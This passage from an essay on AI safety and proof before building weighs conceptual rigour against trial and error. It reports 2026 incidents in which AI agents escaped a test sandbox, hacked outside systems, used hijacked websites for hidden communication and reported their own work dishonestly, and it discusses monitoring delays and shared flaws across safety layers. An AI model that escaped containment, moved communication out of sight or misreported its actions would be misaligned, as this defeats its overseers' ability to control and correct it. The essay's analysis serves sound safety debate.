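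*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) helps to explain why a method that has worked so well for building AI might not work for controlling it. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes conceptual rigour (using clear ideas), epistemic rigour (establishing scientific understanding) and operational rigour (making systems perform reliably in practice). He argues that AI developers substitute operational rigour for understanding. They can do this because a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, is both a measure and a target. Developers can keep improving a system by scoring it, changing it and scoring it again, without knowing why a change helped.

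The history of AI gives LeCun some support. Early researchers built systems from explicit rules that they could trace step by step, but these systems broke down outside narrow settings. Neural networks outperformed such systems with much less theory. Even now, researchers can predict how a network's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they cannot reliably tell when an input is too unlike the training data for the network to handle.

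For alignment, Nguyen reverses the order and puts conceptual and epistemic rigour first, because alignment concerns what systems must not do. A benchmark can mislead us about whether a system will do those things. In one study, image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because they had learned to rely on the background. An AI that behaves well in tests might likewise be responding to some feature found only in tests.

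His contrast between AI and other fields is too sharp. He writes that reliable technology typically emerges from theoretical understanding, but arches, governors and early steam engines did not. The distinction between "do" and "must not do" is not quite enough either, because a boiler must not burst, and boilermakers learned a great deal about preventing that by trial. AI has a greater need for theory because a single exception might be disastrous and the system might help to bring it about.

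### When failure is final

The strongest inference from the cases is that a sound argument must come before building wherever failure would be final, because trial and error is no use if nobody can try again after the first serious error. But the inference holds only under certain conditions, and people dispute all of them.

Yampolskiy thinks losing control of superhuman AI could be final, while LeCun expects well-behaved AI systems to contain the others. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI and judged that 82 per cent had incompatible conclusions. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, not values, so evidence could in principle settle the matter. In practice it may not, since an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months produced little agreement.

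A further condition is that developers can't approach the dangerous system in small, survivable steps. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company can't predict every problem from theory and must learn by testing systems in the real world. LeCun also expects gradual progress. Gradual progress helps only if the problems of a superhuman AI appear earlier in a milder form and people act on them. Other bridges had already shown milder forms of the problem that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

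The argument must also let us tell a safe design from an unsafe one. It needn't be a complete proof. The argument that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air, for example, was not one. Yampolskiy would dispute that anybody could produce such an argument for a superintelligence, and if he is right, he has to defend a ban directly.

Finally, waiting must do less harm than going ahead, which depends partly on whether other developers wait too. Zhao, the OpenAI researcher who feared that competition with China would lead to reckless risks, would probably doubt that they will wait. Others think the benefits of building are too large to postpone.

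Some developers already accept part of the inference. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". It requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. OpenAI went further in September 2026. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, it said that developers should not pursue AI systems that would independently build their successors "unless and until it can be done safely". This is close to Yampolskiy's demand, though OpenAI did not say what would count as showing that it can be done safely.

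### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to confine them to a sandbox, an environment designed to keep programs from reaching anything outside it.

The incident could be seen as the kind of recoverable failure LeCun has in mind, since nobody died and OpenAI changed its methods. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training models intended for release, stronger isolation for untrusted code and wider monitoring. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this type while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar response to a separate case, in which a model designed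 for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

There are also good reasons to treat the incident as a warning. The agents escaped during a test, before any release, so testing a dangerous ability was itself dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the incident underscored growing risks. The repairs were incomplete, and in September another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot.

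People can't repair a failure they don't know about, and outsiders can't learn from one that a company doesn't disclose. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication earlier in the year. Agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board. Company officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without disclosing it. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking outside systems during a test.

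The new monitoring also shows why speed matters. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within another 30. An agent that took one action a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. Fermi knew in advance that he would have time to push in a control rod, but nobody knows how quickly a superhuman AI could make itself impossible to stop.

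The warning seems more important. The incident shows that people can recover when control fails at the present level of capability, which few had doubted. It also shows that a leading developer misjudged its own containment, and that correcting the mistake took more than one attempt.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a possible standard between proof and trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

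Suppose a developer claims that an AI can't reach the internet during training. The safety case would divide this into smaller claims, for example that no cable or wireless link leads out, that no program inside can change the network's settings, and that no employee will carry a message for the AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can attack the weakest. The assumptions are stated openly, as with a modern cipher, but most of the steps are only probable, unlike those in Rabin's proof. The argument also covers only one system in one use, so it would not establish indefinite control. Every new generation would need a new safety case.

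In September 2026 OpenAI set out how a developer might make such a case before training a new model. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure this would be enough but thought that, if fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today". OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests showed that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done and at staying within the scope of its task. Unlike LeCun's turbojets, which became safer as they improved, the newer model was less safe in some respects.

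By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of development and says that the company's most advanced models should train without live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the containment. This is a sensible test, but it may not cover a model that becomes stronger during training than the models that tested the containment.

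OpenAI relies on several layers of protection. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions and fail independently, one dangerous action in a thousand gets through, but if a shared flaw makes them all miss the same actions, one in ten does. A good safety case would therefore have to show that the layers don't share flaws, which is difficult when the AI can search for such flaws.

Who judges the case also matters. OpenAI says that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Steamboat owners similarly paid their own inspectors under the weak 1838 law.

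### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Under the two principles that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control, which Yampolskiy has argued for years.

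They suggested defining the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For three words with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words, and a lower perplexity is better.

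This resembles the role of k in Fermi's pile, because developers would watch one number and stop at a set value. But physicists knew from theory which values of k mattered, and no theory identifies a perplexity at which people would lose control of an AI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

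The criterion for passing the first threshold is more promising. It would concern whether people can reliably monitor a model, which OpenAI says becomes harder as models grow more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this to a 22 November essay in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring they need before each threshold. Monitoring is closer to control than prediction is, and developers can measure it in existing systems, but being able to monitor a model would not show that they could stop what they saw.

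Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The two commitments are compatible only if development stops before humanity loses control, and nobody yet knows where that point is.

### The cost of waiting

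Critics of waiting for proof say it would postpone large benefits. OpenAI lists faster scientific discovery, new treatments for disease and stronger defences against cyberattacks. Another OpenAI statement describes what Brockman calls a "defenders window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen important systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. A long pause might waste it. Waiting could also hold back science, which was LeCun's complaint about the neglect of neural networks. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* quotes a similar warning from the computer scientist Jack Edmonds, who thought it unfortunate if any rigid criterion held back useful methods that failed to meet it. The post still defends studying simple cases first, because researchers can extend what they learn there to harder ones.

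Whether delaying superhuman AI is worthwhile depends heavily on the length of the delay, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year out of roughly 8 billion, or 0.75 per cent. On the very generous assumption that superhuman AI would prevent all those deaths, and counting only lives, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year delay would have to reduce it by about 15 points. Somebody who shares Yampolskiy's estimate of the risk would accept either delay, but somebody who puts the risk at 1 per cent would accept only a short one. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the thresholds fall to 0.075 and 1.5 points. Including future generations would usually strengthen the case for caution, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

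The case for waiting is weaker if the proof might never come, because the forgone benefits keep growing while the reduction in risk can't exceed the whole risk. Supporters of a ban can reply that people need not give up most of the benefits while they wait. Yampolskiy's ban would allow narrow systems, which might produce many of the medical advances. How many is uncertain, and OpenAI's case for building smarter AI assumes that more general systems will do better.

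OpenAI argues instead that safety "does not stand in the way of progress" but allows it to go further. This is persuasive for failures that would damage public trust or force a long shutdown. It is less persuasive where caution immediately puts a company at a disadvantage, and OpenAI said that its pause in September did hurt its competitive position. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to any safety incident.

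A developer that waits alone may let a less careful rival build superhuman AI first. Common standards would reduce that problem, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for wanting them. But the standards would have to govern how people use a controllable AI as well as whether they build one, because a proof that people could control it would not stop them from handing control over. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that competition would push people to give AI systems more and more authority even if researchers had solved alignment, since anyone who kept a person involved in decisions would fall behind.
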